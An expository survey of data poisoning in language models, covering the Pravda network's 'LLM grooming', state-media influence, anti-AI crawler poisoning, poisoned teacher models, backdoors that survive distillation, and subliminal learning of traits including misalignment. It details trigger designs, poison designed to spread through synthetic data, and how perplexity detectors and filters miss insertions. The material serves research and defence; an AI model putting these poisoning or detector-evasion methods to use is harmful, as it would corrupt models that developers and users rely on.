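The best-known case of suspected deliberate contamination is the Pravda network, a group of websites that spread pro-Kremlin claims. It published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a report on a multilingual language model whose developers wanted to keep the network out of their data. Few people seem to read these sites. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit organisation, concluded in February 2025 that the likely aim was to influence AI systems, a tactic that became known as "LLM grooming".

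False claims from such a site can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. The chatbot may search the web while answering and repeat a page it finds. The model itself is then unchanged, and the problem disappears when the search engine drops the page. Or developers may have included the page in the training data, so that the model repeats the claim even without web access. Only this second route is data poisoning. When a chatbot is connected to the web, testers cannot easily tell which route a false claim took.

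Much of the alarm began with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. In March 2025 it reported that leading chatbots repeated the Russian network's claims in 33% of their answers. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) attributed this to training in its headline, but the NewsGuard report it quotes says the network infiltrated "the retrieved data" of chatbots, which suggests that the chatbots found the claims through search.

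Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, disputed NewsGuard's 33% figure. They objected that NewsGuard had not published its full set of questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that mentioned a false claim in order to warn about it. In April 2025, they ran their own audit, asking ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok 13 questions several times each from Britain and Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, only 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site.

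All 34 answers that cited the Pravda network were responses to narrow questions about details that mainstream news had not covered, and almost all came from Copilot. Four cited the network to support a false claim. Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to data voids, which are subjects on which a search finds little reliable information, so the chatbot uses whatever is there. They argue that if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

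Their result suggests that a rate of one in three is too high for ordinary questions. It is weaker evidence against deliberate manipulation, because someone who publishes millions of articles can fill a data void on purpose, and Alyukov and colleagues acknowledge that voids may be created artificially. An audit of web-connected chatbots also cannot rule out an effect of training. With only 13 questions, the percentages depend heavily on which ones the team chose.

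Later audits have mostly found that chatbots resist such claims. In May 2025, NewsGuard found that Anthropic's Claude gave false information in response to 3 of 45 prompts about the network's claims, but cited none of the network's sites in those responses. Claude did worse in a 2026 NewsGuard audit, in one case treating a fabricated report attributed to the French magazine *Le Point* as real.

In July 2026, journalists and NewsGuard researchers asked six popular chatbots 30 questions about Russian, Chinese and Iranian falsehoods for NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The chatbots debunked the claims about three quarters of the time. NPR counted an answer as a failure if it repeated the claim first and added doubts later, so some failures did contain a warning. Under a looser standard, where an answer passed if any part of it challenged the claim, the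 chatbots failed less often than the first page of ordinary search results.

The false stories in NPR's test first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, so the chatbots probably found most of them through search. State-aligned sources also appeared more often in Claude's failed answers than in its successful ones. These results show how well chatbots judge what they find online, but they provide very little evidence about whether anyone has poisoned their training.

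### State media and the training route

The strongest evidence that propaganda can reach models through training comes from research on state-controlled news. In the six studies of *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked for state-coordinated news in open training datasets, ran pretraining experiments, audited commercial models and compared countries. They found that the less free a country's media, the more favourably models described its government when asked in that country's language. Questions about China's leaders, for example, drew more positive answers in Chinese than in English.

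The researchers concede in Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* that none of the studies could prove the claim alone, because commercial developers do not disclose their training data. Together, the studies are still persuasive, since the pretraining experiments test the cause directly and the audits show the expected pattern in commercial models.

The audits date from 2023 and 2024. Solomon Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated a memorisation test in which a model is given half of a phrase from state media and has to complete it. Newer models completed the phrases considerably more often than older ones. This shows that they have memorised more state-media text, though a model can memorise a slogan without its answers supporting it.

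Governments have published state media for decades, mainly for human readers, and they censor much of the text that would contradict it. The Pravda network, by contrast, publishes in English and other languages in which reliable reporting on the same events is plentiful. It has certainly published more than the 250 documents that planted a gibberish trigger in experiments, but changing what a model says about a well-covered war is a different task. DFRLab found the network's pages in Common Crawl, so they are available for training. No published audit has isolated their effect on a released model.

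Language models now write some of this propaganda too. *Propaganda Forensics* (2026) examined text from CopyCop, a separate network of imitation news sites that serves a pro-Russian influence operation. It concluded that a language model, most likely from Meta's openly available Llama 3 family, had generated the text. The operators chose the falsehoods and used the model to write the articles. This makes the poison cheaper to produce and, because the wording can vary, possibly harder to filter.

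### Campaigns to poison AI crawlers

Opponents of AI have begun to contaminate training data in protest. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini*, published in August 2026, describes an online movement that aims to make future models less useful by feeding them misleading or corrupted material. Website owners can take part by serving junk text to the crawlers that collect training data.

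This is indiscriminate poisoning, so the 250-document result, which concerned one planted response to a trigger, is little help to the movement. Halder and colleagues found that general damage depends on the poisoned share of the data.

By a rough calculation, the protesters would need 22 billion tokens of junk to make up 0.1% of a 22-trillion-token corpus, or 22 million pages of 1,000 tokens each. If filters kept 3.0% of junk pages, the rate that *Anti-AI in the Wild* measured with FineWeb's filters, crawlers would have to collect about 730 million junk pages. An average Common Crawl snapshot contains 2.74 billion pages, so more than a quarter of a snapshot would have to be junk. A developer would probably notice that and could block the sites responsible.

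The movement is more likely to spoil what models learn about particular subjects. If most of what is online about a rare craft or a small town comes from sites that serve corrupted text, a model has little else to learn from. This would also hurt people who use search engines or chatbots to find those sites. No public test has shown that the movement has made a released model worse.

### What crawl operators and developers filter

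Common Crawl leaves most filtering to the developers who use its archive. According to Visokay and colleagues, it has changed its crawling policy to combat link spam, in which people create many sites that link to one another to look important. This change may exclude some machine-written pages, but it is not a filter for AI text or propaganda, and Pew, Graphite, and Visokay and colleagues all found plenty of AI text in Common Crawl's snapshots.

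Commercial developers disclose little about how they filter training data. Meta told NPR that its protections include "filtering the data the model learns from", but did not explain what it removes. TildeOpen's developers give more detail, saying they blocked sites on public and custom lists of disinformation sources, along with domains under European Union sanctions, which include the Pravda network.

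They also filtered Russian-language text more strictly than other text. They argue that because Russian law punishes some opinions, web pages from Russia over-represent the state's view of subjects such as the war in Ukraine and gay rights. The argument fits the findings on state media, although stricter filtering may also remove harmless Russian writing. A list of blocked sites is easy to apply and works well against a known publisher, but it doesn't catch the same claims on unlisted sites.

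Developers could also use a detector to remove AI-written pages in general. Suppose models wrote 200 of 1,000 pages, and the hypothetical detector catches 80% of machine-written pages and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. Removing every flagged page would discard 160 machine-written pages and 40 human ones. The machine-written share would fall from 20% to 5%, a good result for losing one human page in twenty.

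The same filter would discard much more human writing on some parts of the web. At the 28.5% false positive rate that Visokay and colleagues measured on bilingual pages, it would remove more than a quarter of the human-written text. In tests on languages other than English, Open Pangram missed nearly two thirds of the AI text, so a filter based on it would leave most of that text in place. Many developers would also have little reason to remove text just because AI wrote it, since they add trillions of tokens of AI text themselves.

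## A poisoned teacher model: when its synthetic data passes the poison on

Web text comes from millions of authors, but a synthetic dataset often comes from a single teacher model. If an attacker has poisoned that model, any answer it generates could carry the poison to the student model.

In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) measured how much poison passes from a teacher model into its answers. Ordinary poison was almost absent from the answers, but poison they had designed to spread appeared in more than half of them in most versions of the attack.

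### How the experiment worked

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3, an open model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, on 4,000 or 5,000 question-and-answer pairs, of which 2% (80 or 100) were poisoned. They then gave this teacher ordinary questions from another part of the same dataset and collected its answers as synthetic data. In this set-up, the attacker can poison the teacher's training data but cannot control what the developer later asks the teacher.

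Three of the six scenarios had no trigger. In one, the poison added a slanted opinion about Donald Trump. The main text describes the slant as positive, but the planted sentences listed in the appendix are all negative. Another planted the false claim that the mathematical constant *e* is about 3.14 (it is about 2.718). The third made the teacher name OpenAI as the best technology company.

The remaining scenarios were backdoors. When a question contained the trigger, the teacher would comply with a harmful request, respond with negative sentiment, or refuse an ordinary request. The team planted each backdoor with five published methods.

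### Ordinary poison almost disappears

In ordinary poisoning, the planted content takes up a whole training example, such as a question about Trump with a hostile answer. This worked well on most teachers. Poison in question-and-answer form had an attack success rate of 100% for the slanted opinion and the false fact, but only 5% for the recommendation. Four of the five backdoor methods reached at least 85% in every scenario.

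Very little of the poison got into the synthetic data. Liang and colleagues put the infection rate below 0.1% in their text, but their tables show higher rates in several cases, up to 0.45% for the backdoors and 1.10% for the false fact. All of these are below the 2% poisoning rate, so the synthetic data diluted every ordinary attack.

The poison spread so little because the poisoned subjects seldom came up. The team examined about 4.3 million questions from three public datasets and estimated how many touched on a poisoned subject. The four estimates were 0.00%, 0.09%, 0.23% and 0.24%. Even a teacher that always gives the planted answer can infect at most 0.24% of its output. The measured rate of 0.20% for the slanted opinion fits this limit well. Backdoors should spread even less, because people hardly ever type a rare trigger by accident.

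The 1.10% for the false fact fits less well, since the 0.00% estimate came from the reasoning dataset in which the team planted the false fact. This may be because a worked solution can mention *e* when the question does not, so a count of questions misses some places where the poison can appear.

Adding more poison to the teacher's training data would not help the attacker much. The attack success rate cannot exceed 100%, so the infection rate cannot exceed the share of questions on the subject. With that share at 0.24%, a poisoning rate of 2% shrinks about eightfold in the synthetic data, and a poisoning rate of 40% shrinks about 170-fold. This assumes that the poison appears only in answers about its subject, as it largely did here.

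A very large synthetic dataset could still poison a student model even if only a small share of its answers are poisoned, because Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share. At an infection rate of 0.2%, a million answers would include 2,000 poisoned ones. An experiment with a few thousand answers cannot test this risk, because 5,000 answers would include only ten.

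Clean data can strengthen a backdoor. In *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on 600 poisoned examples and saw the planted behaviour in 8% of answers to questions with the trigger. After they added 20,000 clean examples of the same kind, the rate rose to 72%, probably because the model learned from the contrast to link the behaviour to the trigger. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), however, mixing in clean data could weaken an attack if the defender had enough trusted data.

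### Poison designed to spread

For their second result, Liang and colleagues put the planted claim inside ordinary answers on unrelated subjects, and the teacher learned to insert it whatever the question was. They compare this to a computer virus, which attaches itself to a harmless file. In a letter to an estate agent about houses with large gardens, one poisoned teacher inserted near the end that people believe Trump is a bad person, then returned to the house search.

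The table gives the range of infection rates across the versions the team tried. The poisoning rate was 2% throughout.

| Scenario | Ordinary poison | Poison designed to spread |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted opinion | 0.00–0.20% | 1.3–85.6% |
| False fact | 0.22–1.10% | 0.2–62.4% |
| Biased recommendation | 0.02–0.06% | 0.4–87.8% |
| Backdoor: harmful compliance | 0.00–0.12% | 22.0–66.7% |
| Backdoor: negative sentiment | 0.00–0.45% | 53.0–70.8% |
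| Backdoor: refusal | 0.00–0.40% | 26.3–78.7% |

Most versions reached between 20% and 88%, which is 10 to 44 times the poisoning rate. Four versions hardly spread, at 1.3% or less, and one reached 14%. So putting a claim inside ordinary answers usually amplified it strongly, but not always.

Part of the explanation is that the behaviour no longer depends on a rare subject, so almost any question can set it off. Liang and colleagues did not test why a teacher that saw the claim in 2% of its training examples repeated it in more than half of its answers. A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would repeat it in about 2% of them. The training sets were small and the model went through them three times, which may have exaggerated the effect.

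The infection rate also sometimes overstates the harm, because it counts every answer that contains the planted words, even if the rest of the answer contradicts them. In one infected solution, the teacher wrote that *e* is 3.14 and immediately added that this is actually the value of π, so a student trained on that sentence might learn the correction.

Poison this common is also easier to see. If 20% of the answers contain a planted claim, someone who reads ten at random has an 89% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.8¹⁰). Nearly all readers would notice a political remark in a letter about gardens, but they could miss a false detail in a technical answer, particularly if its wording varied.

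### The cost on the teacher and the effect on students

The poison that spread best often worked less well on the teacher. The attack success rate for the slanted opinion fell from 100% to between 27% and 78%. The rates for the negative sentiment and refusal backdoors mostly fell from nearly 100% to between 18% and 64%. In their conference slides, Liang and colleagues say there seems to be a trade-off between poisoning a model and infecting its output.

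The trade-off did not appear in every attack. The harmful-compliance backdoor lost almost none of its effectiveness, and the biased recommendation's success rate rose from 5% to as much as 95%. For the backdoors, mixing ordinary and spreading poison brought attack success on the teacher back up to between 70% and 100%, with infection rates of 25% to 79%.

Liang and colleagues trained a series of five models, each on synthetic data from the one before. Attack success fell steeply after the first generation with ordinary poison, but stayed stable and sometimes rose with spreading poison. According to the abstract, attack success in students is comparable to that in their teachers. For the mixture, however, the researchers do not promise a high rate in students, because the synthetic data passes on mainly the spreading half of the poison.

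Liang (2026) warns in *VIA*, a later summary for general readers, that poison planted in an open model could reach every model distilled from it. The experiments followed only one line of students, trained without added human data or any check on the teacher's answers, so they do not show that poison would spread this widely. Mixing in clean text or removing repeated sentences, as many developers do, might have stopped the poison from being passed on.

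### A detector based on surprise

The team also tested a way to detect the poisoned examples by their perplexity, the measure of improbable text that Souly and colleagues used. If a model gives each token that actually comes next a probability of one in 20, the perplexity is 20. A planted sentence unrelated to its surroundings tends to cause a sudden peak in perplexity. The detector moves along the text, averaging perplexity over a few neighbouring tokens at a time, and flags the text if any average crosses a fixed threshold.

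| Tokens averaged | Clean texts wrongly flagged | Crude insertions caught | Smoother insertions caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13.6% | 87.2% | 29.2% |
| 5 | 14.0% | 72.4% | 30.0% |
| 7 | 4.8% | 40.8% | 11.6% |

The crude insertions were sentences placed at random in an answer. The smoother ones fitted the surrounding text, which made them more predictable to the model, and the best version of the detector caught only about 30% of them. But the smoother insertions also lowered the infection rate, from 58% to 23% for the slanted opinion and from 57% to 14% for the false fact. They made no real difference to the rate for the recommendation.

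False alarms would be a bigger problem in a training set where few texts are poisoned. Liang and colleagues report that 87% of the texts flagged in the test with crude insertions were poisoned, but half of all the texts in that test were poisoned. In a training set of 5,000 examples with 100 poisoned ones, the same detector would catch 87 of the poisoned examples and wrongly flag about 666 clean ones, so only 12% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. With smoother insertions, the figure would be 4%. A developer could discard every flagged example, but 71 of the 100 smoother insertions would remain, and even a small number of poisoned examples can matter.

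### How far the results reach

All the study's results come from one 8-billion-parameter model and small fine-tuning sets. The team repeated only some of the runs, so most of the figures have no margin of error. The tests of attack success without a trigger seem to have used only 41 questions for the slanted opinion and 19 each for the false fact and the recommendation, because the reported percentages are all multiples of 1/41 and 1/19 respectively. If so, a difference of ten percentage points is about two answers in the smaller tests and four in the larger one.

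Both results depend on which questions the teacher is asked. The teacher learned the poison from answers to one dataset's questions and then answered more questions from the same dataset. This probably helped the spreading poison, because the teacher was writing the kind of answer that contained the planted claim in its training data. A developer with quite different prompts might see less of it. Ordinary poison would be more effective if the developer's prompts concentrated on the poisoned subject.

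In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, Chaudhari, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested whether a poisoned teacher model passes bias to a student trained on its output. Their attacker is a contractor who helps write the teacher's fine-tuning data and knows roughly which tasks the student's developer will later use. In one example, a model that summarises product reviews ends its summary of a complaint about broken glass by recommending a made-up shop. With 25 poisoned examples, a poisoning rate of 0.25%, the teacher gave biased answers on the chosen task 69.4% of the time, and the student did so 76.9% of the time.

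Dilution failed here because the developer's prompts matched the poisoned task. If a tenth of the prompts belonged to that task, the infection rate would be about 7%, or 28 times the poisoning rate. The further increase from teacher to student is modest by comparison.

In a broader version of the attack, the planted bias appeared 6 to 29 times as often in the student as in the teacher on tasks that neither the poison nor the distillation had covered. The 29-fold increase partly reflects a low rate in the teacher, which must have been below 3.5% because the student's rate cannot exceed 100%. Even so, a developer who tests only the teacher can badly underestimate how often the student will give biased answers.

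### Backdoors that pass through distillation

None of this shows what happens when the student also learns to match the teacher's probabilities, which contain information that the text leaves out. Suppose a backdoor raises the teacher's probability of refusing a harmless question from 0.01% to 0.1%. In 3,000 written answers, that would add about three refusals. A student trained on the probabilities can learn from the slight increase in all 3,000.

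Even so, existing backdoors mostly fail to transfer this way. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) trained clean students to match the probabilities of six backdoored versions of Llama 2 on a public set of instructions. Attack success rates ranged from 10% to 93% on the teachers but stayed below 6% on all the students. The triggers appeared in about 1% of the instructions or not at all, so the students had little chance to learn the backdoors.

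De Muri and colleagues then designed triggers specifically for distillation, and attack success in students rose to about 60%. The attack worked across four model families, and often even when the attacker had guessed the wrong distillation dataset. But one student complied with harmful requests 45% of the time even without the trigger, compared with 63% with it, and ordinary safety tests would catch that. The attacker also needed full control over the teacher's training, not just the ability to slip in a few examples.

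Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, provide the closest independent check on whether ordinary backdoors are diluted. They used a trigger of this newer type that made teachers refuse harmless requests 99% to 100% of the time. Students trained only on the teachers' written answers to ordinary prompts refused 0% to 3% of the time when the trigger was present. Students trained to match the teachers' probabilities on the same kind of prompts refused 19% to 86% of the time. The result extends Liang and colleagues' finding to other model families but not to larger models, since the models tested had 600 million to 4 billion parameters.

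Text did pass on other things the teacher had learned. When the teacher had been trained on the questions from a difficult science test, students trained on its unrelated answers scored about 5 percentage points higher on that test. Such knowledge seems to affect much of what a teacher writes, while a backdoor leaves most answers unchanged. In subliminal learning, a student can pick up a teacher's trait even from lists of numbers.

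### When the trigger is in the student's prompts

The protection weakens if an attacker can also get the trigger into the developer's prompts, because the teacher then writes the planted behaviour into the dataset. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) tested a backdoor that caused refusals, distilling three families of models on 3,000 prompts each. When no prompts contained the trigger, the backdoor did not transfer in any family. In the Qwen family, 60 triggered prompts were too few to transfer it, but with 150 the student refused 95% of the time when the trigger was present. It also refused 44% of the time when given a similar nonsense string, so it had learned the trigger only approximately.

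As a control, Sumit and colleagues trained students on the same prompts without a teacher. They paired the 150 triggered prompts with the planted refusal and the rest with answers written by people. When the trigger always came at the end of the prompt, the Llama and Gemma students learned the backdoor almost as well as they had from a poisoned teacher. Only the Qwen student, the smallest at 500 million parameters, needed the teacher to learn it. Some of the apparent inheritance may therefore be ordinary poisoning of the student's own dataset, which checking the teacher would not prevent.

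A newer technique, on-policy distillation, seems to pass backdoors on more easily. The student generates its own answer to each prompt, the teacher supplies probabilities for every token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The attacker needs a few prompts that contain the trigger, but doesn't need to supply any harmful answers.

Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel*, tested this with teachers of 3 to 32 billion parameters. When 0.5% of the prompts contained the trigger, the attack succeeded in the students 32% to 72% of the time. At 2%, they compared methods on a single pair of 3-billion-parameter models. The attack succeeded 89% of the time after on-policy distillation, compared with 57% after training on the teacher's text and 62% after training to match the teacher's probabilities on that text.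 The on-policy student also misbehaved more often without the trigger (16% of the time, against 7% for the student trained on text), although both figures varied between runs.

Removing every harmful answer the student wrote during training did not stop the backdoor from transferring. The student learned it from the difference between the teacher's probabilities with and without the trigger. When Fu and colleagues erased that difference, the trigger no longer changed the student's behaviour much. They propose a defence based on this finding.

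Luo, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Does On-Policy Distillation for Safety Pose Backdoor Risks?*, studied what happens when a developer uses a poisoned teacher to make a student safer. Without the trigger, the student became safer, complying with less than 5% of harmful requests. With the trigger, a 3-billion-parameter student complied with about 67% after training on 1,000 clean prompts and a further 3% that contained the trigger. Ten triggered prompts were enough to reach the same level after 16 passes through the data, although there was almost no sign of the backdoor after eight.

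Small students with larger teachers were harder to infect. At 3% poison they showed almost no effect under the standard amount of training, but at 10% one reached 98%. Luo and colleagues also tried limiting how strongly the teacher's feedback could change the student. This delayed the backdoor in several settings but did not reliably prevent it.

| Study | What the student learned from | Prompts with the trigger | Attack success in students |
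|---|---|---|---|
| Mansurov and colleagues | Teacher's text | None added | 0–3% |
| Mansurov and colleagues | Teacher's probabilities | None added | 19–86% |
| De Muri and colleagues, existing backdoors | Teacher's probabilities | About 1% or fewer | 1–6% |
| Fu and colleagues | Teacher's text | 2% | 57% |
| Fu and colleagues | Feedback on its own answers | 2% | 89% |
| Luo and colleagues, 16 passes | Feedback on its own answers | 1% | 67% |

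The rows come from different models and planted behaviours, so only comparisons within a study are exact. The rows still suggest two precautions for a developer who cannot vouch for a teacher. One is to take prompts from sources that outsiders cannot add to, since searching for an unknown trigger is rarely possible. The other is to train on the teacher's text rather than its probabilities. This may not sacrifice much, because in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment, text passed on the teacher's knowledge of the science test as well as probabilities did. Training on text alone would not stop poison that the teacher writes into its ordinary answers, as in Liang and colleagues' second result.

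## Traits passed on through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, one model passes a trait to another through text unrelated to that trait. In the best-known demonstration, a model instructed to love owls wrote only lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists began naming the owl as its favourite animal.

### The owl experiment

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told a model from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family that it loved owls, using a system prompt, an instruction that precedes every conversation. This model, the teacher, then continued short lists of random numbers, and a filter discarded every answer that contained anything other than numbers in the requested format. The researchers fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model, without the system prompt, on the remaining answers and asked it 50 differently worded questions about its favourite animal.

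The student mentioned the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60% of the time, according to *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), Nature Asia's press release for the version published in *Nature* in April 2026. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, did so 12% of the time. The control was needed because fine-tuning on lists of numbers could itself have changed how the model talks about animals.

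The method that passed on a harmless preference for owls also passed on misalignment, meaning broadly harmful behaviour the developer did not intend. Cloud and colleagues had a misaligned teacher write number lists and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The student still gave harmful answers to ordinary questions.

In a more realistic version, the misaligned teacher wrote step-by-step solutions to maths problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked harmless. The student still became misaligned, while students of well-behaved teachers did not. Developers who train a model on its own output usually apply a similar filter. Teachers also passed on animal preferences to students through computer code.

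The filters might have missed some hints. To check, Cloud and colleagues read many examples by hand, asked language models to classify the data, and put examples into a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait. None of this reliably revealed the trait. Better evidence comes from changing the student model. Numbers from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher passed the preference for owls to another GPT-4.1 nano but not to Alibaba's Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained a general hint about owls, Qwen2.5 should have been able to learn it too.

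Subliminal learning, unlike data poisoning, needs no attacker. A company could pass on a fault it does not know its model has. There are also no poisoned examples to count or remove. In the owl experiment, none of the training examples were about owls, yet the student's preference for owls was 48 percentage points higher than the control's. An attacker could still exploit the effect by planting a trait in a model that others use to generate data. Unlike model collapse, subliminal learning takes only one round of training.

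### Why imitation pulls the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about neural networks in general. If the teacher and student start from the same parameters, one small enough step of training the student to imitate the teacher cannot move the student away from the teacher, whatever inputs the developer uses.

The core of the argument is short. Let Δ be the change in parameters that gave the teacher its trait, and let J be a table showing how much each output changes when each parameter changes slightly. On the inputs used for imitation, the teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about JΔ. As Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, set it out, a training step that reduces this difference moves the student's parameters in the direction

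JᵀJΔ

where Jᵀ, which is J with its rows and columns swapped, converts a difference in outputs back into changes in parameters. To find out whether this direction points towards the teacher, multiply it by Δ, parameter by parameter, and add up the results:

Δ · JᵀJΔ = |JΔ|² ≥ 0

The right-hand side is a sum of squares, so it cannot be negative. It is zero only if the teacher's change does not affect the outputs the student imitates.

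A model with two parameters, a and b, shows how this works. Both start at 0, and the output on the imitation inputs is a + 2b. Training moves the teacher to a = 0.3 and b = 0.1, so its output rises to 0.5. The student has only that output to match. Because b affects the output twice as much as a does, a small training step might move the student to a = 0.05 and b = 0.1, which is closer to the teacher. If training continues until the student's output is also 0.5, it ends at a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. The student then matches the teacher's output exactly on the imitation inputs, but any behaviour that depends only on a is a third as strong as in the teacher.

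So the theorem does not guarantee that a particular trait will pass to the student at full strength. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) shows that in the simplest case, where the teacher took only one training step on a task, imitating the teacher cannot make the student worse at that task, to a first approximation. The theorem covers only the student's first training step, while real training takes thousands. It also concerns a teacher whose parameters have changed, whereas the owl teacher had the same parameters as the student and differed only in its prompt.

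Experiments with small networks suggest that the pull lasts beyond the first step. Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated a test by Cloud and colleagues with a network that recognises handwritten digits. The network had one output for each digit and three spare outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits. The student started from the same random parameters as the teacher and learned only to match its three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55% of real digits on average, compared with 10% for guessing, although it had never trained on one.

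At each training step, Kitkana and Arora compared the direction that improved the imitation with the direction that would have improved digit recognition. The two were almost at right angles, but they overlapped slightly on 78% of steps. When they removed the overlap from each step, accuracy fell to 10%, though the student still learned to imitate the spare outputs just as well. The slight overlap, repeated over many steps, was therefore enough to teach the student to read digits.

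Zhang and Chen found that the pull weakens if the teacher has moved far from the starting point. They also tested outputs that have little to do with the trait, using a teacher that confused trousers with sandals in pictures of clothing but still read digits correctly. The student imitated only the teacher's digit outputs. In a small ordinary network, the student made the clothing error 41% as often as the teacher. In convolutional networks, which are designed to process images, it almost never made the error. A shared starting point is not enough if the trait does not affect the outputs that the student imitates. The same reasoning may apply to the backdoors that did not pass through ordinary text in Mansurov and colleagues' tests, whereas an instruction to love owls applies to every answer.

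### How fragile the effect is

Several teams have repeated the number experiment on open models, typically with 10,000 lists, and found that small changes in the set-up can make the effect disappear. Most of them fine-tuned with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computing resources by leaving the model's original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on. The rank sets the size of the add-on.

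Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that in Qwen2.5 the effect was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and vanished when they trained all the parameters. It also depended on the system prompt. Before training, the model named the wolf 8.9% of the time. After training at rank 32 on numbers from a teacher model that preferred wolves, it did so 50.4% of the time with the system prompt used in training, but only 12.9% of the time without a system prompt.

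*Subliminal learning happens at every rank*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, reports that the effect appears at every rank, and also when all the parameters are trained, if the developer adjusts the size of the training steps and uses enough data. The title of the work it replies to therefore claims too much. The effect needed far more lists when all the parameters were trained, up to a million. Going through 25,800 different lists twice also worked better than going through the same 10,000 lists 40 times. The reply does not dispute that the effect depends on the prompt, which could limit the harm in practice, because users and companies write their own prompts.

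The teams also disagree about which models are susceptible. Nief and colleagues found no effect in Meta's Llama 3.1. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) trained Llama 3.1 on 30,000 lists, and it named the teacher's animal almost every time. A developer who finds no effect in one configuration therefore learns little about others.

### Paraphrases that pass on a preference

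Many developers train chatbots on web pages that a model has rewritten, while few train them on lists of random numbers. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (March 2026), Gisler, He and Qiu tested whether a model can pass on a trait by rewriting text, even when the meaning stays the same.

The researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, in its system prompt to love a certain animal, then had it paraphrase each of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as software updates and microscopes, many times. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness, and removed any that contained words connected with the animal. They then fine-tuned a student, a fresh GPT-4.1 nano, on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases. For comparison, they trained a neutral student on paraphrases from a teacher with no system prompt.

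The researchers repeated the test for dolphins and eagles, using insulting sentences about each animal. For example, the teacher model with a preference for dolphins had to paraphrase a sentence describing them as vicious bullies, without softening it.

| Teacher's favourite | Sentences it paraphrased | Increase over the neutral student (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | Unrelated | 19.1 |
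| Dolphin | Hostile to dolphins | 18.1 |
| Eagle | Unrelated | 11.1 |
| Eagle | Hostile to eagles | 12.8 |
| Owl | Unrelated | 3.6 (not statistically significant) |
| Elephant | Unrelated | 2.6 |
| Wolf | Unrelated | 2.1 |

The hostile sentences made no clear difference. Weakened insults do not explain this, because when another model rechecked the teacher's paraphrases, Gisler and colleagues found softened or reversed statements in at most 0.3% of them. Repetition of the word "dolphin" does not explain the result either. The neutral student trained on the same hostile sentences and named the dolphin 34.4% of the time, close to the untrained model's 31.8%.

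That control also shows a weakness in the test. Training on many paraphrases of a thousand insults to dolphins did not make the neutral student like dolphins any less. Training a model to paraphrase a statement seems to do little to make it agree, so the hostile text was only weak opposition to the preference. Gisler and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that opposing text might block the effect if the task were to express an opinion. No person checked whether the paraphrases were faithful. The preference also increased greatly for only two of the five animals.

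Even so, the study points to a risk in using a model to rewrite web pages. Rewriting removed most triggers from poisoned pages in the tests by Graf and colleagues. But the model can also add traits of its own to clean pages, and comparing each page with its original would not reveal them.

### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for how numbers or paraphrases can pass on a preference. Two are about which parts of the data matter and two are about what happens to the student model, so more than one could be right.

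**Linked tokens.** Zur and colleagues (2025) suggested that a model's output layer ties unrelated tokens together because it has too few dimensions to keep them all apart. Raising the probability of "owl" then also raises the probability of certain numbers, such as 087, and training on those numbers raises the probability of "owl". These links are probably not the main cause of the transfer. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) report that Schrodi and colleagues still found the effect when they trained only on tokens without such links. Blank and colleagues add that a simple link between tokens does not explain why a student that prefers cats never names the cat as its least favourite animal.

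**A few decisive tokens.** Schrodi and colleagues proposed instead that a teacher would write most of the numbers in a list whichever animal it favoured, and that only the few positions where teachers with different favourites would choose different numbers matter. According to Nief and colleagues, the effect disappears when the student does not train on those positions. The idea fits the finding that new lists help more than repeated ones, since each new list may contain decisive numbers that the student has not yet trained on. It explains where the signal is, but not why learning those numbers should make a model favour owls.

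**Log-linearity.** Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, start from a regularity in how language models assign probabilities:

log Pr[r | s, p] ≈ φ(s) · ψ(p, r)

Here s is the system prompt, p is the user's question and r is the response. The formula represents the system prompt as one list of numbers, φ(s), and the question with its response as another, ψ(p, r). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives roughly the logarithm of the response's probability. Each list needs about 10,000 numbers.

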